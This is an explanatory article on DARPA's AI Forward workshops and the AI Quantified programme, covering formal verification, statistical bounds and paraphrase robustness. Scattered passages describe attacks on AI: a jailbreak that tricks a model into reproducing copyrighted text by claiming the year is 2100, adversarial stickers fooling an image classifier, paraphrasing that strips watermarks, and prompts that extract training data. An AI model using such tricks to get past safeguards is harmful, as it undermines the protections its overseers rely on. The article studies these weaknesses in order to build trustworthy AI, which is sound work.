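# DARPA's AI Forward and AI Quantified: the programmes, the officials and the case for guarantees about AI

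## How DARPA works, who directs its AI research, and what a guarantee is

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US military that pays for long-shot research. The government set it up in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and work it funded led to the internet and stealth aircraft. Since 2023 the agency has tried to make artificial intelligence trustworthy enough for life-and-death decisions. AI Forward (2023) gathered research ideas in two workshops. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), announced in 2024, funds mathematical research meant to guarantee what a generative model, the kind of AI that produces text or images, can and cannot do. Both belong to DARPA's office for AI, computing and cybersecurity, which was called the Information Innovation Office (I2O) until May 2026 and is now the Information Processing Techniques Office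 (IPTO).

### How the agency funds research

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency has a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers, and spends roughly $3 billion a year, mainly through contracts. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of the research by value and universities 18%. Six technical offices divide the work by subject, from biotechnology to aircraft.

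A programme manager is an official on a fixed-term appointment who conceives a programme, chooses its teams and directs the work. The appointment lasts two years, with a possible extension to four, and applicants must submit a preliminary idea for a programme with their CV (DARPA, *What is a Program Manager?*). Once the agency's leadership has approved a programme, DARPA publishes a call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement, and outside teams bid. The winners work in phases towards technical milestones, often numerical, that the manager set before the start, and a team that misses them can lose its funding. DARPA uses a faster route, AI Exploration (AIE), for smaller questions. DARPA (2018) described AIE as a series of projects that each have 18 months to establish whether an AI idea is feasible, with a target of three months from announcement to the start of work.

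Few research agencies give one official as much say as DARPA gives its programme managers. At the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, programme managers generally inherit their programmes, must convene panels of outside reviewers and choose projects largely by the panels' rankings. According to the Congressional Research Service, a DARPA manager may consult reviewers but does not have to. The manager in effect selects and ends projects, though the office director and the agency's director must agree. In a programme on whether theory can predict what an AI model will get wrong, one person therefore largely decides how to frame the question, who works on it and which measure counts as success. Some critics blame turnover among managers for duplicated work, because nobody remembers what the agency tried before. Others worry that managers recruit their successors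 from the same circle of researchers.

Projects also typically last longer than most managers stay. *The DARPA Model*, a book on the agency, gives their typical length as four to six years. New managers take over existing programmes and, according to the book, judge for themselves whether and how to continue them.

### The officials

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who specialises in programming languages, directed I2O when AI Forward began. She first worked at DARPA as a programme manager, from 2011 to 2014. She returned from Tufts University in October 2021 as I2O's deputy director and became its director in May 2022. She oversaw more than 50 programmes worth $500 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025). Since February 2026 she has been chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the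 British government modelled on DARPA. She still favours short appointments, saying in ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) that "a time limit accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive".

ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme also seeks quantitative guarantees, in its case for the code, control systems and models that AI produces. Its director, Nora Ammann, has narrowed it to verification tools and cybersecurity. Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that £18 million had moved from training specialised AI to the tools and that the programme would end in late 2027.

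Matt Turek was Fisher's deputy at I2O in 2023 and still held the post in March 2024, when he gave the interview in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). Before DARPA, he worked at the software company Kitware from 2007 to 2018, according to The Org's *Matt Turek*. Kitware now builds a testing toolkit for AIQ.

The most important manager for AIQ is Patrick Shafto, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University who works on the mathematical foundations of learning. According to DARPA's profile *Patrick Shafto*, he joined the agency in September 2023 after two years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and until that year he was also chief scientist of Redpoll, an AI startup he had co-founded. A full four-year appointment would end in September 2027.

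The people above him have changed. Stephen Winchell became DARPA's director in May 2025. According to DARPA's profile *Stephen Winchell*, he came from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, where he ran the AI and autonomy portfolio, and had earlier been chief engineer of Project Maven, the military's "algorithmic warfare" team. Patrick Lincoln took over I2O in October 2025 after a career at the research institute SRI. DARPA's profile *Patrick Lincoln* lists formal methods, the mathematical verification of software, first among his interests. The deputy director is now J.F. Mergen, according to DefenseScoop's May 2026 article *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*. Mergen joined the agency in January 2020 to run cybersecurity programmes.

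On 20 May 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that I2O would take back the name Information Processing Techniques Office, under which it had funded early AI and computer networking in the 1960s. Lincoln described the choice as a return to the first principles of computing. According to DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*, the office's aims now include "assured" AI systems and an effort to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". The office published its new office-wide call for proposals, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), on 22 June.

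### Three kinds of assurance

People who call an AI system assured may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for everything DARPA has tried since.

They may mean a test score, such as a model getting 920 of 1,000 questions right. The score alone doesn't measure how well the model's performance on those questions carries over to untested ones, which researchers call generalisation.

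They may mean a probabilistic bound, which supplies such a figure at the price of some assumptions. Suppose the questions are independent random draws from some source, and nobody used them to train or select the model. Write p for the model's true error rate on that source, p̂ for the error rate on the test, and n for the number of questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then states that

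P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The left side is the chance that the test understates the model's error rate by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is about 0.039 when n = 1,000. If a model got 8% of the questions wrong, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 11.9%. On average, a tester who follows this procedure will get a wrong bound in no more than one test out of twenty.

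The inequality's main appeal is that it requires no knowledge of how the model works. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. Four thousand questions reduce it to 1.9 points, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 1.5 million. The bound also holds only for questions from the same source as the test. If the test photographs all show deserts and the system is used in snow, the bound doesn't apply. An enemy makes this worse by choosing the inputs deliberately.

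The strongest kind of assurance is a proof that covers every input. The prover states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and derives it from the program's text by logic, so the conclusion holds even for inputs that nobody has thought of. Ordinary testing cannot cover every input for large programs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) quotes engineers at Amazon Web Services who called the number of states their code could reach "astronomical", and in systems that large a one-in-a-million event happens every second.

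A guarantee, in the sense AIQ requires, is a statement about a system's behaviour that is proved from stated assumptions and holds either for every input or with a stated probability. The Hoeffding bound meets this definition, unlike the score alone.

### HACMS: a proof that met its attackers

Much of DARPA's confidence that proof can work outside mathematics comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Fisher created during her first stint at the agency. According to DARPA's *HACMS* programme page, the goal was vehicle software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it is correct and secure. The programme ran in three phases of 18 months. At the end of each, a "Red Team" of professional hackers, who had the source code and all the design documents, tried to break in.

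Before the researchers changed anything, the Red Team attacked the vehicles and found serious holes in every one. The hackers connected to a small commercial quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The researchers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines, and proved three things about the result. The quadcopter was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks. It would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. Any proper message that reached it would eventually get through to the motor controller. This last property covers only messages that reach the quadcopter, because an enemy with a jammer can still stop them from arriving. The Red Team had six weeks to attack the new version and did not get in.

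In the second phase, the researchers put an ordinary camera application on the quadcopter's mission computer, because real vehicles always contain some software that nobody has verified. They isolated it with seL4, a microkernel (the innermost core of an operating system) that its designers had already proved correct, and gave the hackers full administrator rights inside the camera's compartment. The hackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but Fisher and colleagues report that everything critical to flight kept working. The hackers also failed to break out of the same kind of compartment on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, the Red Team later repeated its attack on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and failed again.

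Fisher and her co-authors were judging a programme that she had created, but the attack tests are stronger evidence than the usual self-assessment because the hackers' job was to expose the researchers' failures. Such tests mainly probe a proof's assumptions, since a correct proof needs no Red Team to confirm it but may still prove the wrong thing. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers could not touch the vehicle. As an example of how assumptions fail, Fisher and her colleagues cite work from 2011 in which researchers ran random test cases through C compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but these were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware that it relied on. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case of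 wrong code in the verified middle of the compiler.

All of this depended on a written specification, an exact statement of what the software must do. "Discard every message without valid credentials" translates into a condition on bits, and a proof checker can compare the code with it line by line. The difficulty of writing the specification also affects how much work a project takes. One sentence is enough to specify that a compiler's output must behave as the source program prescribes, and the CompCert compiler took three person-years, including the proof. A microkernel's specification can't be stated so briefly. The seL4 team spent two person-years on 10,000 lines of microkernel code and eleven more on the proof, which ran to about 480,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues also attribute the extra work to the microkernel's tangled structure. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the method works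 in principle, and bets that AI can now reduce the work the proofs require.

Proofs that took less work would not have helped much with the camera application, though. The researchers proved that its failure could not spread, but not that it interpreted images correctly. It is hard to see how they could have proved that, since nobody knows how to write "there is a person in this picture" as a condition on pixels. People build systems that learn from data largely because they lack such specifications.

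### AI Next

DARPA had noticed the problem by September 2018, when it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The money went to some 50 new and existing programmes, according to DARPA's *AI Next*. In the announcement, DARPA listed machine learning's faults, including its dependence on good data, its inability to adapt or to explain its results, and its "limited performance guarantees". The campaign's key areas included robustness and reliability, faster vetting for security clearances, and lower power consumption. But the campaign emphasised new abilities. Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, wanted machines that could recognise an unfamiliar situation and adapt to it, as partners in solving problems. The key areas did not include a mathematical theory of when to trust such machines. Trust was the subject of the next campaign, AI Forward, which began in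 2023.

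## AI Forward, 2023: the workshops and what followed

DARPA conceived AI Forward before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*, and announced it in February 2023 (DARPA, 2023). In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Fisher said that roughly 70% of the agency's programmes involved AI in some way. She said that AI was delivering extraordinary new capabilities but "struggles with being trustworthy", and that researchers sometimes struggled to understand why it worked.

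Turek was concerned that companies were building AI for other purposes. Luckenbaugh's *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'* quotes him as saying that commercial language models suited low-risk work such as drafting documents, but "start to break down" when they have to summarise a large body of intelligence reports. They sometimes invented information or cited nonexistent scientific papers, which in intelligence analysis would amount to fraud. Hersey's *Pentagon seeking trustworthy, reliable AI* (2023) reports that he told a naval conference in April 2023 that there was a "misalignment" between the needs of defence and of private industry. He gave some reasons at the CSIS event in March 2024. A company can choose where to use AI, while an adversary may force the military to use it in situations it did not choose. Companies also tend to assume an internet connection, which troops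 in the field may lack.

DARPA's experts named three areas of research that they thought trustworthy AI would need. Foundational theory was to establish what is possible, set limits on what a particular system can do, and inform the guardrails around it. A guarantee in AIQ's sense would have to come mainly from this theory. AI engineering was to provide ways to build systems that work predictably in the real world as well as in the laboratory. Human-AI teaming was to produce systems that people of varied backgrounds could work with as they would with a reliable colleague.

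### The workshops

The first workshop took place online from 13 to 16 June 2023, and the second in Boston from 31 July to 2 August. Applicants described their expertise and the ideas they considered most important, and a panel of government AI experts picked those who seemed able to come up with new ideas. DARPA admitted about 100 people to each workshop, the most that its facilitator, KnowInnovation, thought it could handle. Turek expected to accept 25 to 30% of applicants, which implies some 670 to 800 applications. Many others asked to sit in, but Fisher refused them all because passive observers tend to make participants disengage.

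Participants began by finishing the sentence "Wouldn't it be great if" on sticky notes, which they put on a wall and sorted into groups. They then split into small teams, picked ideas, and asked what would make each one possible or impossible, with some participants assigned to find fault. The teams further developed the ideas that enough people wanted to keep working on. They reduced about 800 ideas, many of them overlapping, to 35. At the end of each workshop they wrote three-page white papers and recorded ten-minute videos.

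According to Fisher, the most popular technical themes were human-AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), describing social norms and values, and defending against the "weaponization" of values. Participants also often raised attacks that use AI. Other proposals included better evaluation, systems that reason about their own strengths and weaknesses, federations of different AI systems instead of a single large one, and AI that runs on modest hardware in the field.

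The alignment theme included the question of how an AI system could describe intent formally. This is perhaps the workshop topic most directly relevant to proof, since it might supply part, but not all, of the specification that learned systems lack. An officer could write "keep the drone 200 metres from any civilian" as a condition on distances, but the drone would still have to recognise civilians, which poses the same difficulty as the HACMS camera application.

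Little else on Fisher's list resembles foundational theory, perhaps partly because of the workshops' format. An idea advanced if it attracted a "critical mass" of enthusiasts in a group that DARPA had picked for its variety, and a theorem about generalisation would probably have interested only a few specialists.

### What the officials meant by trust

In March 2023, on the page for a podcast episode with Fisher, DARPA (2023) said her office defined the AI it wanted as systems "we can trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so". Turek used almost the same words at CSIS a year later. The phrase also appears in DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide*, which is about In the Moment, a programme on whether people would delegate decisions such as battlefield triage to algorithms. Shafto, who also runs AIQ, managed In the Moment.

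The definition requires that people be willing to rely on the system and that they be right to do so. Turek described evidence that one condition can hold without the other. In DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI, people tended to trust a system too much if their first encounters with it went well, and too little if they went badly. A good demonstration can therefore lead users to trust a system without showing that it is reliable. Research on teaming can help people to adjust their trust, but somebody still has to find out how reliable the system is.

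Turek told DefenseScoop that an AI system can misunderstand a goal because it lacks the context to tell which ways of achieving the goal will have side effects. He also worried that adversaries would deploy AI sooner than the United States, and that people would use it to automate phishing or to generate disinformation and the websites to carry it. At CSIS he said that the guardrails on language models broke down "pretty easily". His host, Gregory Allen, gave the example of a model that refuses to reproduce copyrighted text until the user claims the year is 2100 and the copyright has expired.

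Fisher's most detailed statement on risk is a monograph with 22 co-authors, so not every view in it is necessarily hers. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, summarised a workshop held at Google that June. They argued that nobody knew everything generative models could do, because researchers kept discovering abilities that no one had designed. They called for new measures of performance, since accuracy scores are of little use for judging open-ended answers. They also thought it extremely hard to remove every risk, and recommended several layers of defence: training models towards chosen values, filtering their inputs and outputs, and using "red teams" to attack the system.

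One of their examples is watermarks, statistical signals that a developer hides in AI-generated text so that a detector can recognise it later. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text caught 97% of watermarked text at first, but only 15% after five rounds of automatic paraphrasing. Barrett and colleagues concluded that no provably robust watermark existed and that researchers had to rely on experiments, which they often carried out badly. An experiment in which a watermark survives one attack does not show that it would survive others.

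Fisher discussed the monograph in December 2023 on The Gradient's podcast. The episode, *Kathleen Fisher* (2023), also covered the trade-off between flexibility and guarantees in systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Turek saw promise in such hybrids too, and thought they might be easier to inspect, need less data and fit on small devices. But he said at CSIS that he had never been less certain which technical approach was right, and he wanted DARPA to pursue several.

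### The bridge comparison

Turek used bridge building to explain to DefenseScoop what he thought AI lacked. Engineers know before they start how far a bridge must span and how much it must carry. They divide the problem into smaller ones, such as which beam will bear a given load without bending too far, and they know how the solutions fit together. AI developers, he said, work like people who build a bridge, drive cars and trucks over it, and rebuild it differently each time it falls down, until it stays up and "we call it good".

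Much of this is right. For a language model, the equivalent of span and load would be a list of the requests it must handle and a definition of a good answer to each. Nobody can write either for a general-purpose model. Engineers can calculate how a structure will behave from how its beams behave, but nobody can do the same for a model and its parts. Turek wanted research on how to break an intelligent system's abilities into components that work predictably when combined.

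Trial and error is worse for AI than his comparison suggests, in two respects. A bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry will also carry a van, so one heavy test covers all the lighter traffic. But a language model that passes a hard question may still fail an easier one, or the same one in other words. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model may answer "What is 6+7?" correctly and still go wrong when asked whether it is true that 6+7 is 13. An enemy will also look for a model's weaknesses, which traffic doesn't do to a bridge. At CSIS, Turek described how attackers can use their knowledge of an image classifier to design stickers that make it mistake a tank for a school bus.

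Scaling laws are probably the closest thing language models have to an engineer's load table. They are trend lines that researchers have fitted to experiments, and they predict how accurately a model will guess the next fragment of text as developers give it more parameters and data. They do not predict whether the model will summarise an intelligence report without inventing anything. Some researchers argue that better guessing requires an internal model of the world, and so leads to general intelligence. Turek told CSIS that he still regarded this as a hypothesis.

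But the comparison overstates how reliable bridge calculations are. A structural calculation covers only the forces that its author included. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough for the steady wind pressure its designers had calculated, but it collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940 because they had not allowed for the way moving air could set the deck twisting. A theory of AI would likewise cover only the conditions included in it.

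It is also a little unfair to AI. Turek himself told CSIS about Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme that applied formal methods to machine learning. Its researchers built a learned system for avoiding other aircraft, tested it in a real aeroplane, and showed that they could make "assured statements" about certain classes of algorithm. Collision avoidance suits this approach because the distance between two aircraft is a number and a safe minimum is easy to specify, whereas most of what people ask of a language model is hard to specify in this way.

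### Three small projects

DARPA had planned to fund two AI Explorations, its 18-month feasibility projects, on the basis of the workshops. By October 2023 Fisher expected to launch three, and DARPA credits AI Forward in its descriptions of all three.

The earliest call for proposals, in November 2023, was for Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci), a project to build an "autonomous scientist" that would propose and refine hypotheses and experiments. DARPA's *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery* identifies the main obstacle as each field's background assumptions, such as the electrochemical properties of valid proteins, which researchers had to build into AI systems by hand. The agent was meant to work these out itself and use its own uncertainty to decide what to learn next. The project's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, wanted to do for scientists what code generators had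 done for programmers, according to Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered 'autonomous scientist' to help researchers* (2023). DARPA offered up to $1 million and asked for at least a tenfold improvement in both speed and the size of problem the system could handle. The project is complete, but DARPA's page lists no results.

DARPA's Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) took up the workshop idea of slowing people down. Companies have a commercial reason to make their chatbots effortless to use, which may encourage users to accept answers uncritically. FACT proposes algorithms that track the assumptions on each side of a conversation, estimate the consequences of acting on an answer, and interrupt when the stakes are high. The system might list its assumptions and ask whether they are valid, or ask the user, "Have you explored other options?"

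Malihe Alikhani of Northeastern University leads one FACT team, with colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Southern California, according to Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*. The University of Maryland lists another project, under Jonathan May. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Alikhani team's case for friction. It argues that dialogue research has tried to minimise friction even though studies of human conversation have long recognised the value of an unhurried pace.

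An interruption is most useful when the AI is likely to be wrong. If "Are you sure?" appears after every answer, users will probably learn to click past it, so the system needs a good estimate of its uncertainty. The team's project page, BECAREFUL, also lists its research on how sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, affects such estimates.

DARPA sought proposals for simulating people and AI systems working together in a programme called Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT), Bennet (2024) reported in *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity*. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a plan to use generative AI and expert feedback to create "digital twins", artificial stand-ins for a variety of human teammates, and have them carry out tasks that resemble military operations. Researchers would then measure how often a team completes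 its task compared with a baseline, and how well the AI adapts to its simulated partners. Simulation lets researchers run far more trials than they could with soldiers. But the results carry over to real teams only if the stand-ins behave like real people, including when they are tired or frightened, and researchers would need trials with real people to check that.

FACT and EMHAT were about how people work with AI, and FoundSci was mainly about giving AI a new ability. None of the three was meant to produce a guarantee. None was devoted to foundational theory, the first item on DARPA's list, although Fisher made the white papers available to all the agency's programme managers to draw on for later programmes.

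Turek still considered the underlying problem unsolved in 2024. *The Security Risks of Generative AI* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2024) summarises a panel that year at which he called for foundational theories of how to evaluate AI models. He wanted to know which classes of questions an AI can answer and which AI is best for a given class of problems. He named In the Moment and AIQ as the DARPA programmes working on evaluation.

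## AI Quantified, 2024: Shafto's argument and the programme's design

DARPA announced AIQ on 29 May 2024 and published the call for proposals six days later. The programme put Turek's two questions to mathematicians.

### Shafto's argument

DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), the article that announced the programme, presents Shafto's case for it. The argument has four steps:

1. Testers give AI systems quizzes of the kind they would give to people.
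2. A model that answers a question correctly may fail the same question in other words.
3. Quiz scores therefore don't show how a model will perform in real use.
4. Anyone who wants a guarantee about untested cases needs mathematics.

The first step is a fair description of much AI testing in 2024. Quizzes work on people because examiners can assume a lot about them. A student who can work out 15% of 80 can almost certainly do it when the question mentions a restaurant bill, but nobody can safely assume this of a language model.

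*The Wording Effect* (2026) gives a good example of the second step. Researchers reworded a school maths problem in four ways without changing the correct answer, 188 mm. When they reorganised its sentences, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

Much stronger models are also inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one question, the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all the variants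 in a family, they averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

This supports Shafto, but less directly than it seems to. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam does not measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common errors were misjudging positions or paths in an image and miscounting objects. A model can make either mistake even when the question is not reworded. Repetition alone also explains part of the fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the wording never changes.

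*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from that of chance. It tested four older models on each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to the same question were more likely to be one right and one wrong if the wordings differed. For the model Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, this happened 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. The second step therefore holds, at least for models of that generation.

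The third step is only half right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, which AIQ partly funded, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions for 13 models from 2025 or earlier. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but many changes in individual answers cancelled out in the averages. One small model's score on the misconceptions test stayed the same when the researchers took its majority verdict across the rewordings, yet that verdict differed from the original one on 23% of questions. Larger models were steadier. For GPT-4.1 on school maths, the figure was 3%, although 15% of the question sets still contained conflicting verdicts.

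*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four AI systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice that a patient's diagnosis might depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

A score often predicts the average on reworded questions, but it does not show which answers will change with the wording. An analyst who has a model sort ten thousand documents may care mostly about the average, but an officer who asks one question before a strike cares about that one answer. Testers also can't count on the average staying stable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports that adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 10 to 12 points under three wordings and by 51 points under a fourth.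 Rewording is also a mild change compared with a new subject or an enemy who chooses the inputs.

Shafto's argument ends with the claim that "we want guarantees about generalization, and math is required for that". This is true almost by definition if a guarantee has to be proved. It isn't true of predictions, which people can make by extending a trend line. Shafto is betting that a theory would let testers say more about untested cases than trend lines and larger tests can.

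Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make a similar bet in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 authors include Nora Ammann, now of ARIA. They argue that tests alone cannot guarantee safety because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They suggest that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might let testers extrapolate from a limited set of cases to a broader one. They also cite the history of bridges, a comparison DARPA uses too. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory, though better materials presumably also helped.

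### The call for proposals

In its call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA undertook to test the hypothesis that mathematics, together with advances in measurement and modelling, will make it possible to quantify AI capabilities with a guarantee. It called existing assessment methods "ad hoc" and listed some of the consequences. One was that researchers had thought certain abilities appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew, when the suddenness came from poor scoring. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it will get 59% of answers right, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump to a tester who marks only whole answers. DARPA also cited evidence that simple prompts could extract thousands of characters of a model's training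 data, and that larger models were more susceptible.

According to the official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), the goal is to assess models "without access to internals". This matters because the parameters of many leading models are secret. Researchers may still study the internals of open models, which have similar architectures, to develop their methods.

DARPA divided the problem into three capability levels, which IC News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day* defines briefly. The level of specific problems concerns how individual inputs map to outputs. For example, if a model has summarised one intelligence report correctly, will it also summarise a slightly different one correctly? DARPA suggested several tools, including Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change, and information bounds. Information bounds limit how well a model can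 perform, based on how much information its output carries about its input; if the output carries none, the model can be right only by chance.

The next level concerns classes of problems and their combinations. A model that translates Russian well and understands radar manuals in English may still be unable to translate a Russian radar manual. Testers cannot try every combination, since a thousand skills make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. DARPA pointed to work that tries to infer a model's hidden ("latent") skills from its results, and to mathematics that describes how parts combine. If a theory could predict performance on combinations from performance on single skills, testers would need to measure only the thousand skills.

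At the most ambitious level, natural classes, researchers start with a class of problems and ask which architecture suits it, if possible before anyone has trained a model. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. It suggested looking for invariants, properties of an architecture that stay the same whatever the training. For example, a network that only adds up numerical codes for the words in a sentence gives the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", however it is trained, because addition ignores order. Analysing real language models takes subtler mathematics. One candidate is optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another. Mathematicians can apply it to a language model because the model represents words as points in space and moves them at every layer.

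The work is divided into two technical areas, TA1 and TA2. TA1 teams derive mathematical results about generalisation and write software to demonstrate them. TA2 teams test those results on real models at scale, and a government team helps design the tests. DARPA barred organisations from working in both areas, so no organisation tests its own results. It encouraged all teams to publish their software under open licences.

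For the tests, DARPA specified Meta's language model Llama and at least one of five other models: Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft; ViT, an image classifier; LLaVA and Kosmos-2, which handle both pictures and text; and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The evaluators would "close" open models by training them further, presumably so that the theorists would not have seen their parameters. These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Their age matters little for a theorem about an architecture that developers still use, but a regularity observed only in Llama may not hold in its successors.

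The programme has two phases of 18 months, each ending in an evaluation. Phase 1 covers specific problems and classes of problems, and phase 2 covers combinations of classes and architectures. DARPA amended the call several times in the summer of 2024 but kept this structure, according to Grantexec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. Teams were to budget for a start on 15 January 2025, so the programme would have ended in January 2028. Kitware's three-year contract began in May 2025, according to the contracts database HigherGov. On either timetable, Shafto's appointment will end before the final evaluation, and a successor will have to judge the results.

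### Lipschitz constants and the distance between sentences

Of the tools DARPA suggested, the Lipschitz constant bears most directly on Shafto's point about rewording. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the distance between the inputs. In other words, the output can change at most L times as much as the input.

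Let f(x) be the probability that a model answers question x correctly. Suppose testers have established that this probability is 0.95 for one question, and mathematicians have proved that L is 2. Then the probability of a correct answer is at least 0.95 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.75 for any question at a distance of 0.1 from the first, even if nobody has tested it. At a distance of 0.475, the lower limit reaches zero and no longer rules out any probability.

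Testers therefore need a tested question close to every question the model might be asked. If questions varied in only one respect, on a scale from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced tests would put every question within 0.05 of a tested one. If questions varied in ten independent respects, the same coverage in each would take ten billion tests. This is perhaps why DARPA also suggested methods that measure the dimension and curvature of the relevant spaces. If real questions occupy only a small and smooth part of the possible ones, far fewer tests might be enough.

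All of this assumes a defined distance between inputs. For photographs, researchers can easily add up the differences in brightness between corresponding pixels, although the total may not match what people notice. Distance between sentences is much harder to define. "Do not fire" and "Do now fire" differ by one letter but mean the opposite, while "Do not fire" and "Hold off shooting" share no words but mean nearly the same. Researchers often use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then measure the distance between the lists. But that distance depends on how the model represents meaning, which would need its own guarantee.

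Faghih and colleagues needed an elaborate procedure to decide whether two questions meant the same. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, had a language model check that both versions asked for the same information, and used another model to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test. That is good enough for an experiment, but the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, with some errors, and the Lipschitz inequality requires a number for every pair.

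A small Lipschitz constant isn't always desirable, either. A model should respond very differently to "Do not fire" and "Do now fire". Ideally, the distance between two questions would be small when the same answer is right for both, but defining that distance in general would require much of what is needed to define the right answers.

### The 5% target

For specific problems, DARPA's target was for a theory's predictions to be "within 5% of the test value". One method it suggested for checking this was to hold back some questions, give the theorists the model's results on the rest, and compare their prediction with the model's score on the questions held back.

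Taken literally, the target allows an error of 5% of the model's score. If the model scores 75%, the prediction may be off by 3.75 percentage points. People often write "5%" when they mean five percentage points, so both readings are worth working through.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% and a perfect theory predicts exactly that. The score on a finite test still varies by luck. With 100 questions, its standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 points, and with 1,000 questions it is about 1.4. The perfect prediction would meet the target this often:

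| Questions in the test | Target means five points | Target means 5% of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 80% | about 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 99% |

With 100 questions, a perfect theory would fail one time in five on the generous reading and two times in five on the literal one, so evaluators need the larger test to tell a good theory from a bad one.

Even then, the target may be too easy. A tester who knows the model's score on 1,000 questions could, without any theory, predict the same score on 1,000 new ones from the same source. If the model's true accuracy is 75%, that prediction will be within five percentage points about 99% of the time, and within 5% of the score about 95% of the time. Rewording the questions would not make the task much harder, since it usually moved the averages in Faghih and colleagues' study by five points or less. The target is demanding only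 when the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

It is also lenient where reliability matters most. A prediction of 99% accuracy passes if the model scores 95%, even though the model makes five times as many mistakes as predicted.

Meeting the target would not amount to a guarantee. A curve fitted to past results might predict scores within 5% for years without anyone knowing why, and then fail on a new kind of model. A proof that a model's accuracy lies between 40% and 100% would be a guarantee, but it would probably miss the target. DARPA asks TA1 teams for mathematical results as well as accurate predictions, and AIQ needs both from the same theory.

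### Objections to guarantees

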